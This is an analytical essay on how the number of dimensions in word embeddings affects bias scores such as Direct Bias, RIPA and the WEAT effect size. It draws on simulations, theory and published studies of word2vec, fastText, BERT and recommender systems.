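Subtracting the average vector removes the common component, but the remaining variation is usually still uneven across directions. *Axis Tour* (2024) states that the theory holds when no single coordinate dominates the dot product. If a few directions have much more variance than the rest, they account for most of the dot product and the length. The other directions count towards d but barely affect the cosine.

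For centred vectors, let λ_i be the variance along the i-th principal direction. The average squared dot product between random pairs is the sum of the λ_i², and the squared length of each vector is about the sum of the λ_i. The variance of the cosine is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\cos)\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}=\frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

where d_eff is the effective dimension. It equals d when all the variances are the same and is smaller otherwise. Suppose that 30 of an embedding's 300 directions have ten times the variance of the other 270. The sum of the variances is then 570 and the sum of their squares is 3,270, so the effective dimension is about 99. Random pairs of words behave as they would in an evenly spread embedding a third of the size.

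Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that one can estimate the effective dimension of centred vectors by inverting the variance of their cosines. Centring is essential because inverting the variance of GPT-2's raw cosines would give more than 100,000 dimensions for vectors that have 768 entries. *ABID* also uses the angles between data points to estimate how many dimensions the data actually occupy.

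The baseline for Direct Bias also depends on the gender direction, g. The variance of a word's cosine with g is roughly the variance along g divided by the total variance. In the 300-dimensional example, the baseline would be about 0.106 if g were one of the 30 strong directions and about 0.033 if it were one of the weak ones. A Direct Bias of 0.08 would be below the strong-direction baseline but more than twice the weak-direction one.

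For the Google News vectors, the uncertainty appears moderate. Cosines between random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.074 instead of the predicted 0.058. If cosines with the gender direction had the same spread, the baseline would rise from 0.046 to 0.059, and the score of 0.08 would be about 1.4 times the baseline instead of 1.7. Zhang and colleagues found a roughly comparable figure of 0.053 for common words, which suggests that the simple prediction may be close.

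The vectors in the 2019 study may also be anisotropic. Evenly spread vectors would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.035 at 512 dimensions. The lowest value marked on Mirzaev and colleagues' axis is 0.07, so the averages for their random pairs seem to have stayed well above that baseline.

How the effective dimension changes as an embedding grows is therefore an empirical question. If it grows more slowly than d, cosines will fall more slowly than 1/√d even when there is no association, and a plot of cosines against d could level off as if they had reached a floor. Plotting them against the measured effective dimension would help, though the variance along g could still change at a different rate.

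Research on transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 gives reasons to expect uneven growth in some models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposed causes of anisotropy in transformers, including the training objective, differences in word frequency and the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words. In the paper's experiments, training updates were concentrated along directions already prominent in the models' internal activity. The paper also notes that a few dominant directions reduce the number of dimensions the vectors effectively occupy, which may help a model generalise. Skip-gram and GloVe use different training methods, so these findings may not apply to the 2019 embeddings.

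Huang and colleagues treat the random baseline as an idealised reference because of anisotropy, and add a control that uses the real vectors. They subtract each human-written passage's vector from that of its AI-written counterpart, reverse the signs of randomly chosen differences and measure the alignment again. This removes any consistent direction but keeps the uneven spread. Sign reversal would not work for Direct Bias, because reversing a difference does not change the principal component. An equivalent control would be to compute many substitute directions from random word pairs and compare the occupations' Direct Bias along them with the bias along g.

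### Simulations with centred and uncentred data

In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) simulated the effects of a common component and of concentration separately. He drew sets of 500 vectors with 2 to 10,000 dimensions from seven distributions, including normal, heavily skewed and mostly zero ones. He analysed each set as drawn and again after centring the coordinates and scaling them to equal variance.

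In the raw data, distributions with only positive values kept a clearly positive mean cosine at every dimension. If each entry has mean μ and variance σ², the mean cosine approaches μ²/(μ² + σ²) as dimension rises. For a Poisson distribution with mean 3, one of those tested, this gives 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. The vectors have nothing in common except that their entries are positive, and adding dimensions does not bring their cosines closer to zero.

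After standardisation, the mean cosine fell to zero for all seven distributions, and the standard deviation declined roughly as 1/√d. Beyond about 100 dimensions the distributions were almost indistinguishable, so the shape of the distribution matters little once the data are centred and evenly scaled. Lopez Fune used only synthetic data with no meaningful structure, so the simulations show the effect of geometry alone, but not how much of the decline in a trained embedding it explains.

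He also found that small disturbances changed a vector's nearest neighbours more often as dimension rose, and he warns that search systems could become less reliable. Mirzaev and colleagues' profession rankings became more stable instead, probably because the synthetic vectors had no real neighbours, whereas trained vectors contain structure that persists as the noise shrinks.

### Measures that adjust for dimension

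A simple correction is to multiply each cosine by √d. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* does this to keep the spread of its similarity values roughly constant across dimensions. For bias scores, it would make the random baseline about 0.80 at every dimension. But an association with a constant cosine would appear to grow. In the example with s = 0.05, the corrected Direct Bias would rise from 0.82 at 25 dimensions to 1.63 at 1,000. No single scaling factor can keep both the noise and a constant association steady, because only the noise shrinks as dimension increases.

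Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024), in *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, propose replacing cosine similarity altogether. Their starting point is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. For random vectors with entries in a fixed range, the average distance grows with dimension, but the spread around the average stays nearly constant. Their Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric, or DIEM, therefore subtracts the average and divides by the variance:

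$$\mathrm{DIEM}(a,b)=\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{\sigma^2}\Big(\|a-b\|-E\|a-b\|\Big)$$

Here v_max and v_min are the maximum and minimum values an entry can take, E‖a − b‖ is the expected distance between random vectors of that dimension, and σ² is the variance of that distance. Random pairs score zero on average, similar pairs score below zero, and dissimilar pairs score above zero. In simulations, the distribution of scores for random pairs was practically the same in 7 or more dimensions.

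Tessari and colleagues compared DIEM with cosine similarity on 384-dimensional sentence embeddings. For 8,628 pairs of sentences from a standard similarity test, the most common absolute cosine was about 0.8. Across all 74 million possible pairings it was about 0, while the most common DIEM value only moved from about −120 to −100. They regard the drop in cosine as a serious limitation, but most of the 74 million pairings combine unrelated sentences, which can reasonably have a cosine near zero. They also report that the DIEM values differ significantly from those of random vectors, whereas the cosines do not. That difference need not reflect meaning, because the random vectors DIEM uses as a reference have entries spread across the whole permitted range. If the entries of real embeddings cluster near zero, even unrelated sentences will be closer together than the reference vectors.

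Only DIEM's reference distribution is insensitive to dimension. DIEM values for identical, opposite and perpendicular vectors still change with dimension, as Tessari and colleagues acknowledge. Two identical vectors with entries between 0 and 1 score about −23 at 12 dimensions and, by the DIEM formula, would score about −137 at 384. The same DIEM value therefore represents different degrees of similarity in embeddings of different sizes.

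They also state that DIEM is unsuitable for vectors scaled to length 1. For such vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so distance carries the same information as cosine similarity and concentrates in the same way. DIEM therefore can't simply replace cosine similarity in Direct Bias, which compares word vectors with a unit vector and ignores the word vectors' length. One could still use DIEM to compare a word's distances from *he* and *she* without scaling the vectors, but those distances would depend on vector length, and so partly on how often each word occurs.

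## What added dimensions do to a learned association, in theory

Unlike the vectors in the random baseline, trained word vectors share patterns, so the effect of a larger embedding on a gender association depends on what training puts into the extra dimensions. If those dimensions encode information unrelated to gender, the cosine can fall while the association stays. But they may also correct an association that a small embedding exaggerates, or add one that it does not capture.

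### A smaller cosine with the same gender gap

Split a word vector w into its component a = w · g along the gender direction and a residual of length r at right angles to it. The squared length of w is then a² + r², so

$$\cos(w,g)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}$$

Suppose that *engineer* has a component of +1 along the gender direction and *nurse* has one of −1, and that both have a squared residual length of 24. Both vectors then have length 5, so their cosines with the gender direction are +0.2 and −0.2. In a larger embedding, the squared residual length might be 99, perhaps because the added dimensions record that engineers build bridges and nurses work on wards. The vectors then have length 10, and the cosines are +0.1 and −0.1. Direct Bias has halved, but the two words are still 2 apart along the gender direction.

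Real embeddings may grow in much this way. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the training objective of skip-gram enough to solve it mathematically. The simplified version behaves much like the original. After training on two billion words of Wikipedia, it completed 65% of a standard set of analogies, against 68% for skip-gram. In the solution, a small embedding is a truncated copy of a large one, apart from a possible rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. Going from 100 to 200 dimensions keeps the first 100 entries of each vector and appends 100 more, which can only make the vector longer.

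The example with *engineer* and *nurse* oversimplifies by keeping the gender direction fixed. Added dimensions also give new entries to the vectors for *he* and *she*, and so to the difference between them. If the new entries of that difference are unrelated to those of *nurse*, its dot product with *nurse* stays about the same while both vectors get longer. The component of *nurse* along the gender direction then shrinks too, because it equals the dot product divided by the length of the difference. Combining several gendered pairs reduces this effect but may not remove it.

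Karkada and colleagues found a similar pattern in analogies. To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", one adds *woman* − *man* to *king* and looks for the nearest word. The average cosine between this prediction and the correct answer fell steeply as they increased the dimension. But when they divided it by the highest cosine between the correct answer and any word outside the analogy, the result was roughly stable in large embeddings. Cosines with other words had fallen too, so the correct answer often remained the nearest. One would expect this if Direct Bias falls mainly because cosines in general shrink. However, the differences between word pairs also became noisier in large embeddings, so the structure behind the analogies deteriorated somewhat.

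### When a linear classifier still separates the words

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the products and assigns the word to one of two groups depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. In the example, a classifier with weights g and threshold zero puts *engineer* and *nurse* in different groups at both sizes. More generally, if a classifier separates two groups of words in a small embedding, it can still separate them after entries are appended to the vectors, by giving the new entries a weight of zero. This is not guaranteed when the embedding is retrained at a larger size, unless the larger embedding preserves what the smaller one contained, as it does in Karkada and colleagues' solution.

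Scaling every vector to length 1 keeps each word on the same side of a boundary that passes through the origin, although it moves words with vectors longer than 1 closer to that boundary. If the boundary does not pass through the origin, scaling can change how words are classified. A word with a component of 3 and a residual of length 4 has a cosine of 0.60, while a word with a component of 1 and a residual of length 1 has a cosine of 0.71. A threshold of 2 on the component separates the two words, but the word with the larger component has the smaller cosine.

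Real words also scatter around their group's average. Suppose male-leaning words have components around +1 along the gender direction g and female-leaning words around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero then classifies 84% correctly. If retraining doubled the scatter along g, accuracy would drop to 69%, although the averages would still be 2 apart. Scatter at right angles to g doesn't affect a classifier that is given g.

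With 300 dimensions, a classifier that has to learn its weights from examples can almost always fit any labels for up to 301 words, even random labels. Separating the training words perfectly is therefore no evidence of an association, and the classifier's accuracy is informative only for words outside its training set.

### Why the reduction can be real for a ranking

Someone who ranks items by cosine could object that gender has less influence on the order if it makes up a smaller part of the similarity. The classifier can find gender in the larger embedding because it ignores everything else, but a cosine ranking depends on the whole embedding.

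Yamagiwa and colleagues interpret a cosine as a sum of similarities along separate axes. One can apply the same idea to the gender direction and the residuals:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{a_u a_v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}+\frac{u_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In the search engine that Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined, suppose that the query and John's page each have a gender component of +1 and Mary's page has one of −1. If all three vectors have a squared residual length of 24, gender adds 1/25 = 0.04 to John's score and subtracts 0.04 from Mary's. If the squared residual length is 99, gender adds or subtracts only 0.01. The gap due to gender falls to a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.02, because the query and the pages are all longer. Direct Bias only halves, because the gender direction has length 1 in both cases.

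Other differences between pages shrink too, but not necessarily by as much. If the residuals are random and spread evenly over 24 dimensions in the smaller embedding and 99 in the larger, the standard deviation of the residual part of the cosine falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The gap due to gender falls from about 0.4 standard deviations to 0.2. Gender therefore counts for half as much relative to everything else, and Mary's page needs a smaller advantage in content to come first.

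Longer residuals do not always have this effect. Suppose instead that the extra squared length of 75 comes from a component that the query and all pages share. Every dot product rises by 75 and every product of lengths goes from 25 to 100, so the order of the pages stays the same, but Direct Bias still falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Mirzaev and colleagues did not distinguish between these cases when they attributed the decline to cosine similarity. For a system that ranks by cosine, the reduction is real if the new dimensions help to tell items apart, but only apparent if they add the same component to every vector.

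### Cosines that depend on training choices

Embeddings can also have different cosines for reasons unrelated to their number of dimensions. Many methods train only on dot products, and different sets of vectors can give the same dot products. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied this in matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict what people will choose. Matrix factorisation learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's choices from the dot products of their vector with the item vectors. Doubling one entry in every user vector and halving the same entry in every item vector leaves all predictions the same but changes the cosines between items.

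The same can happen with words and their contexts. Let *engineer* be (1, 2), *nurse* (−1, 2) and the gender direction (1, 0). The cosines with the gender direction are 0.45 and −0.45. Halving the second entry of every word vector gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with cosines of 0.71 and −0.71. Doubling the second entry of every context vector as well leaves all dot products between words and contexts unchanged. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, although Direct Bias rises from 0.45 to 0.71.

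Whether such rescalings are possible depends on regularisation, the penalty that training places on large values. Steck and colleagues proved that if the penalty applies only to the predictions, every rescaling is an equally good solution, so the cosines are arbitrary. With as many dimensions as items, one of these solutions gives a cosine of zero for every pair of different items. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, there is only one solution apart from rotations, and the cosines are well defined, but they leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three rescalings of the same 50-dimensional model produced very different patterns of similarity between the items.

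Skip-gram also has separate vectors for words and contexts, and its objective depends only on their dot products. The scaling of the learned vectors therefore depends on the starting values and the details of training. If that scaling changes systematically with dimension, it could explain part of the fall in Direct Bias, but Steck and colleagues did not test word embeddings of different sizes.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the ambiguity disappears, because rescaling would generally break that condition. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the angles have already changed. Bouhsine notes that many modern text-embedding models normalise during training. Skip-gram and GloVe do not, so the problem could affect the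 embeddings in the 2019 study. Even with normalised training, scores would not be comparable across dimensions, since random vectors of length 1 still have smaller cosines in larger embeddings.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from rescalings to all invertible linear transformations, which can change cosines but preserve the information in the vectors. It recommends relying on quantities that these transformations do not change. Linear separability is one, because a classifier can adjust its weights to undo the transformation.

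### What a larger embedding records

The case for a real reduction starts from what skip-gram learns. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram implicitly factorises a large table of co-occurrence statistics. Each cell contains the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a word and a context word, minus a constant:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

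PMI is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance, and negative if less often. Training adjusts the vectors to bring the dot product of each word vector and context vector toward the value in the corresponding cell of the table. Matching every cell exactly would take far more dimensions than anyone uses. With fewer dimensions, the embedding only approximates the table, and the difference between the two is called reconstruction error.

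Karkada and colleagues' solution shows how the approximation improves with each added dimension. Their model factorises a table closely related to PMI, and it learns the strongest patterns in that table first. In their notation, λ_k is the strength of the k-th pattern and v_k(w) is the word's score on it. The association of a word with the difference between *he* and *she* is then a sum with one term per dimension:

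$$w\cdot(\mathit{he}-\mathit{she})=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lambda_k\,v_k(w)\,\big[v_k(\mathit{he})-v_k(\mathit{she})\big]$$

The strongest patterns in Wikipedia correspond to broad topics. The first is biography, with words such as *jones*, *scott* and *frank*, followed by government and geography. By the hundredth pattern the words no longer have an obvious theme.

Each new term can be positive or negative, so an added dimension can strengthen, weaken or reverse an association. If the first 50 terms for *nurse* add up to −1.0 and the next 250 to +0.6, the association goes from −1.0 at 50 dimensions to −0.4 at 300, which is a real reduction. If the first 50 terms for *plumber* add up to 0 and the next 250 to +0.3, the larger embedding contains an association that the smaller one lacked. Both are possible, and which is more common depends on the text.

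### Small embeddings may exaggerate stereotypes

Testing whether skip-gram exaggerates gender associations requires a score that applies to both the embedding and the text. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) developed the RIPA score partly for this purpose in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They were also dissatisfied with WEAT, which rated *door* as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but the reverse when they were *woman* and *man*.

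RIPA, which does not divide by the word's length, is simply the component a = w · g from the example with *engineer* and *nurse*. For a single gendered pair x and y it is

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{\|x-y\|}$$

If the embedding reproduced the co-occurrence table exactly, and under some further assumptions about its geometry, this would equal

$$K_{xy}\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

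where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and K_xy depends on the gendered pair but not on w. A word that appears twice as often near *man* as near *woman* has a log ratio of 0.69, and one that appears equally often near both has a ratio of zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore calculate what the score should be according to the text and compare it with the score in the embedding. They did this for skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia, averaging over ten gendered pairs. Negative values are female. The group averages ignore the sign.

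| Words | Score expected from the corpus | Score in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| *housekeeper* | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| *doctor* | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| *architect* | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, average | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words, average | 0.125 | 0.119 |

For *nurse*, the association in the embedding is more than five times as strong as the corpus figure. On average, stereotyped words became 1.8 times as gendered, while neutral words hardly changed. An error in the estimated constants behind the corpus figures would rescale all three groups alike, so it could not explain why only the gendered words became more gendered. A bigger concern is that Ethayarajh and colleagues took the stereotyped words from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with an embedding. Some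 of these words may be on the list because embeddings exaggerate their gender, which would inflate the average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to second-order similarity. Two words have first-order similarity if they often appear together, and second-order similarity if they appear near the same other words, as *nurse* and *she* do. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly would match the direct co-occurrence of *nurse* and *she*. One with too few dimensions can only approximate the table, and may place words with similar contexts closer together than their own co-occurrence warrants.

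In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) set the entries for directly related pairs to zero in co-occurrence statistics from Wikipedia. For gender, such pairs would include *king* and *queen*. Accuracy on the corresponding analogies barely fell, so the indirect evidence in the remaining contexts was enough to recover the relationship.

If second-order similarity exaggerates stereotypes because dimensions are scarce, adding dimensions should bring *nurse* closer to its corpus value. That would be a real reduction in the association, and RIPA could detect it. But Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the exaggeration in one embedding and did not vary the dimension, so the idea that it fades in larger embeddings is an inference from their explanation. Even 1,000 dimensions are far fewer than an exact reconstruction would need, so much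 of the exaggeration could persist at any practical size.

A score closer to the corpus is not necessarily fairer, either. *The SAME score* (2022) criticises an inner-product definition of bias for mostly reflecting co-occurrence in the training data rather than fairness when people use the embedding. The phrase *male nurse* is more common than *female nurse*, so an embedding that reproduced direct co-occurrence more faithfully could make *nurse* look less female, even though the text would be just as stereotyped.

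### Low-dimensional recommenders favour popular items

Experiments with recommender systems provide evidence that too few dimensions can make a bias worse. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) trained matrix-factorisation models of different sizes on film ratings (MovieLens), song listening data (the Million Song Dataset) and product reviews (Epinions). They used 64 to 4,096 dimensions for the films and songs, and 8 to 512 for Epinions. On all three datasets, the smallest models favoured popular items far more than the larger ones did. For films, however, popularity bias was lowest at 512 dimensions, while accuracy levelled off only at about 1,024.

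Ohsaka and Togashi explain this by the number of rankings a model can produce. With one dimension, each user and item is a single number, so the model can produce only two rankings, which in practice are most to least popular and the reverse. With d dimensions and n items, the number of complete rankings is at most n^(2d). For example, four items can be ordered in 24 ways, but a two-dimensional model can produce at most 12 of them. A model with few dimensions therefore cannot reflect every user's taste, and it does best on average by recommending what most people like.

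Measuring only accuracy can miss the problem, because some pairs of models had almost the same accuracy even though the larger model recommended a much wider range of items. The difference also grew when models learned from their own recommendations. Ohsaka and Togashi trained each model on half of the known data, had it recommend 50 items per user, added the recommendations that matched the users' actual choices to its training data, and retrained it. After several rounds, the smaller models had collected data on far fewer items than the larger ones. On the song data, the 64-dimensional model still collected a fair amount of user data, but most of it was about a small share of the songs.

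Popularity bias, however, concerns how often a system recommends an item, whereas a social stereotype concerns a difference between groups of people. A music service that plays the same hits to everyone has an extreme popularity bias but treats men and women alike. With more dimensions, it can adapt to individual tastes and may then recommend different music to men and women. Popularity bias could therefore fall while stereotyping rises. Ohsaka and Togashi's fairness measure likewise concerns how evenly a system spreads recommendations over items, not over demographic groups.

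One part of Ohsaka and Togashi's explanation, that a model with too few dimensions falls back on dominant patterns, might also apply to words. If an embedding has too few dimensions to represent hospital work separately from femininity, *nurse* may acquire a stronger female association than the text supports. They did not test word embeddings, so their results make this more plausible but do not establish it.

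### Larger embeddings may also record more associations

Added dimensions can also preserve stereotypes that a small embedding leaves out. Korchinski and colleagues describe words by yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal, and assume that each attribute influences a word's contexts independently. In this model, attributes that strongly influence context correspond to strong patterns in the co-occurrence table, so even a small embedding contains them. Weaker attributes appear only in larger embeddings. Different kinds of analogy also became solvable at different embedding dimensions in Wikipedia data.

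Gender affects the contexts of many words, so the gender direction probably appears at low dimension. Weaker associations, such as those of a rarely mentioned occupation, might need many more dimensions. The model does not show this directly, because it treats attributes as independent and assumes that a word either has an attribute or lacks it. Stereotypes link attributes to varying degrees.

Added dimensions capture some noise. When Korchinski and colleagues added random errors to the co-occurrence statistics in their model, accuracy on analogies rose with dimension at first, then fell once the embedding was large enough to include patterns caused by the errors. Karkada and colleagues found that the differences between related words became clearer and then noisier as dimension rose. In a corpus as small as Mirzaev and colleagues', many of the weak patterns could be accidental. A classifier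 could still find an accidental association in the vectors, but the association would be weak evidence of wider usage.

The number of dimensions is also only an upper limit on how many patterns an embedding contains. In Karkada and colleagues' solution, a pattern half as strong takes about twice as long to learn. If training stops early, a 512-dimensional embedding may contain little more than a fully trained one of 100 dimensions. Mirzaev and colleagues did not report how long they trained their embeddings, so it is unclear how many more patterns the larger ones had learned.

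The same embedding can exaggerate one word's association and omit another's. As dimensions are added, the association of *nurse* could weaken towards its corpus value while that of *plumber* grows from zero. Direct Bias averages over both words after dividing each association by the length of the word's vector, which also changes.

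## Retraining tests with a score that ignores overall scale

Direct Bias falls whenever cosines shrink, whatever the reason. The WEAT effect size depends only on how large the associations are relative to one another, so shrinking them all by the same factor cannot lower it. If the effect size also falls in larger embeddings, something besides uniform shrinkage must be involved. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, measured the effect size for four kinds of embedding, each at up to seven sizes.

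### Why uniform shrinkage leaves the effect size unchanged

Suppose that every word's association s(w,A,B) in a larger embedding is k times what it was in a smaller one, where k is positive and the same for all words. The averages of the two target sets, m_X and m_Y, and the standard deviation σ_s then also change by the factor k, which cancels:

$$\frac{k\,m_X-k\,m_Y}{k\,\sigma_s}=\frac{m_X-m_Y}{\sigma_s}=d_{\mathrm{WEAT}}$$

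In the example with six invented words, a third entry of 1 lowered Direct Bias from 0.44 to 0.31. It also halved every association, taking *carpenter* from 0.96 to 0.48 and *nurse* from −0.96 to −0.48, but the effect size for {*carpenter*, *engineer*} against {*librarian*, *nurse*} stayed at 1.88.

The effect size also stays at 1.88 in the other version of the example, where the occupations actually move towards neutral, because that move multiplies every association by 0.71. A steady effect size therefore fits both explanations of the falling Direct Bias, but a change in it would rule out uniform shrinkage of either kind as the whole explanation.

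Adding the same amount to every association doesn't change the effect size either. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) found an example in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Young people's names had an average cosine of 0.20 with pleasant words and 0.11 with unpleasant ones, while old people's names had 0.07 and 0.02. Both sets of names are closer to pleasant words, but a reader could easily take the effect size of 1.21 to mean that old people's names are closer to unpleasant ones.

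Schröder and colleagues proved that the effect size lies between −2 and 2 by standardising the associations (subtracting their overall mean and dividing by their standard deviation). For two target sets of equal size, the effect size is twice the average standardised value in X. That average cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when all words in X share one value and all words in Y share a lower one. The effect size is also twice the correlation between a word's association and its membership of X or Y.

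This makes it easy to calculate what chance would produce. Randomly splitting N words into two equal sets would give effect sizes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2/√(N − 1), which is 0.52 for 16 words and 0.29 for 50. The formula does not contain the embedding's dimension, so the effect size, unlike Direct Bias, has the same random baseline at every dimension. But real word sets can produce larger values by chance. For example, flowers resemble one another, so even a direction unrelated to pleasantness may separate them from insects.

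### Changes that do move the effect size

When associations shrink unequally, the effect size can rise or fall, even though the associations are weaker on average. If only the associations of *carpenter* and *nurse* halve, the effect size rises from 1.88 to 2.00, because the associations within each set become more alike. If only those of *engineer* and *librarian* halve, it falls to 1.70.

Noise lowers the effect size by increasing the spread within each set. Suppose one set's associations average +1 and the other's −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the sets contain many words, the effect size is 1.41. Doubling both standard deviations lowers it to 0.89, although the averages are still 2 apart.

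The concentration of random cosines has the opposite effect. A word's association is proportional to its cosine with the attribute direction, the difference between the two attribute averages, and the random part of that cosine shrinks as 1/√d. If one target set has a lasting cosine of 0.05 with this direction and the other has −0.05, the expected effect size is

$$d_{\mathrm{WEAT}}\approx\frac{2\times0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2+1/d}}$$

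This gives an effect size of 0.44 at 20 dimensions, 0.89 at 100, 1.31 at 300 and 1.69 at 1,000. If the lasting part also shrinks as 1/√d, the effect size stays constant.

If cosine geometry were the only factor, the effect size should therefore hold steady or rise as dimensions are added, so a fall would need another cause. The gap between the two target sets might close, which would be a real reduction in bias. Or the attribute direction might become noisier, as the differences between related words did in Karkada and colleagues' larger embeddings.

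### Word2vec and fastText at seven sizes

Rai and Awekar trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on the English Wikipedia of November 2022. For word2vec, they used the continuous bag-of-words version, which predicts a word from its neighbours. fastText also learns vectors for fragments of words. They trained one model of each kind at each of 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 dimensions.

They then ran eight of the ten tests from the original WEAT study. For each test they reported the mean of the seven scores, the standard deviation and the correlation with dimension. The standard deviation and correlation determine the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The table gives an estimate, based on that slope, of how much the word2vec score changes between 20 and 1,000 dimensions.

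| Test | word2vec mean | word2vec correlation | Estimated word2vec change | fastText mean | fastText correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.12 | −0.85 | −1.4 | 0.65 | −0.63 |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.52 | −0.63 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| European-American/African-American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.6 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
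| Male/female names, career/family | 1.85 | −0.84 | −0.1 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| Maths/arts, male/female terms | 1.40 | −0.62 | −0.9 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| Science/arts, male/female terms | 1.26 | −0.56 | −0.6 | −0.18 | 0.43 |
| Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | 1.55 | 0.25 | +0.1 | −0.15 | 0.58 |
| Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | −0.02 | 0.07 | +0.1 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Rai and Awekar conclude that bias varies considerably with dimension but follows no uniform trend, because every kind of embedding has both positive and negative correlations. That is true of the table as a whole, but word2vec looks more consistent than their conclusion suggests. Its score tends to fall as dimension rises in six of the eight tests, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.56, and hardly changes in the other two.

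The tests on flowers and on careers have almost equally strong correlations, but their scores fall by very different amounts. The estimated flowers score falls from about 1.5 at 20 dimensions to nearly zero at 1,000, while the careers score falls only from about 1.9 to 1.8. By this measure, the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family is almost as strong in the largest word2vec embedding as in the smallest.

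The flowers test measures a harmless tendency to associate flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Its score appears to fall more than any other, and the score for instruments and weapons also falls, so whatever lowers the word2vec scores is not specific to social bias. The larger embeddings may be noisier, or may have needed more training than they got. In that case, the lower scores on race and gender would be a side effect of a general loss of quality. But the careers score stays steady, which is evidence against a loss that affects all associations equally.

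The evidence for any trend is also weak. With seven points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to differ from zero at the 5% level. Among the word2vec results, only the correlations for flowers and careers are that strong. Six negative correlations out of eight are not very surprising either. Eight coin tosses give at least six heads about 14% of the time, and the eight tests are not independent because they all use the same seven embeddings. The 1,000-dimensional embedding has the most influence because it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in dimension. If that model trained badly, it could have produced most of the negative correlations by itself.

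Rai and Awekar interpret a positive correlation as bias increasing with dimension, and a negative one as bias decreasing. That only works if the scores are positive, and six of the eight fastText means are negative or close to zero. On the careers test, fastText has a mean of −0.49, so male names lean towards family words compared with female names. The correlation of −0.50 means that the score tends to move further below zero as dimension rises, so this reverse of the usual stereotype becomes stronger. For science and arts, the mean is negative and the correlation is positive, so the score tends to move towards zero or past it.

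Apart from flowers and instruments, every fastText mean is within 0.5 of zero, about what a random grouping of 16 words would typically produce. The correlations therefore mostly describe fluctuations in scores that show no clear association.

Rai and Awekar also state that WEAT scores and their means range from −1 to 1. But the means they report reach 1.85, so the scores must be effect sizes, which range from −2 to 2. The mistake does not affect the correlations, but it could lead a reader to think that 1 is the maximum score.

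### BERT, ELMo and public embeddings

The other two kinds of embedding in the study compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in. Rai and Awekar used five public versions of BERT, with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and three of ELMo, an earlier model, with 256 to 1,024. They put the test words into simple sentences and applied a version of WEAT designed for such models.

BERT's scores tend to fall as dimension rises in six of the eight tests. The strongest correlations are again for the tests of harmless associations, −0.90 for flowers and −0.91 for instruments. ELMo's correlations are evenly split between positive and negative. With only three points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant, so even ELMo's 0.93 for maths and arts could easily be chance.

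These models differ in more than dimension. BERT-tiny has 2 layers and BERT-large has 24, so the larger version also has many more parameters. The ELMo versions also differ in the size of their internal networks. Any trend could come from these differences rather than from dimension, so the word2vec and fastText results are better evidence.

Across all four kinds of embedding, only 5 of the 32 correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about one or two. Four of the five concern flowers or instruments, and the fifth is the word2vec careers test, where the estimated change is only 0.1. The study therefore gives little reason to believe that the effect size for social bias depends on dimension in any regular way, but it is too small to rule this out.

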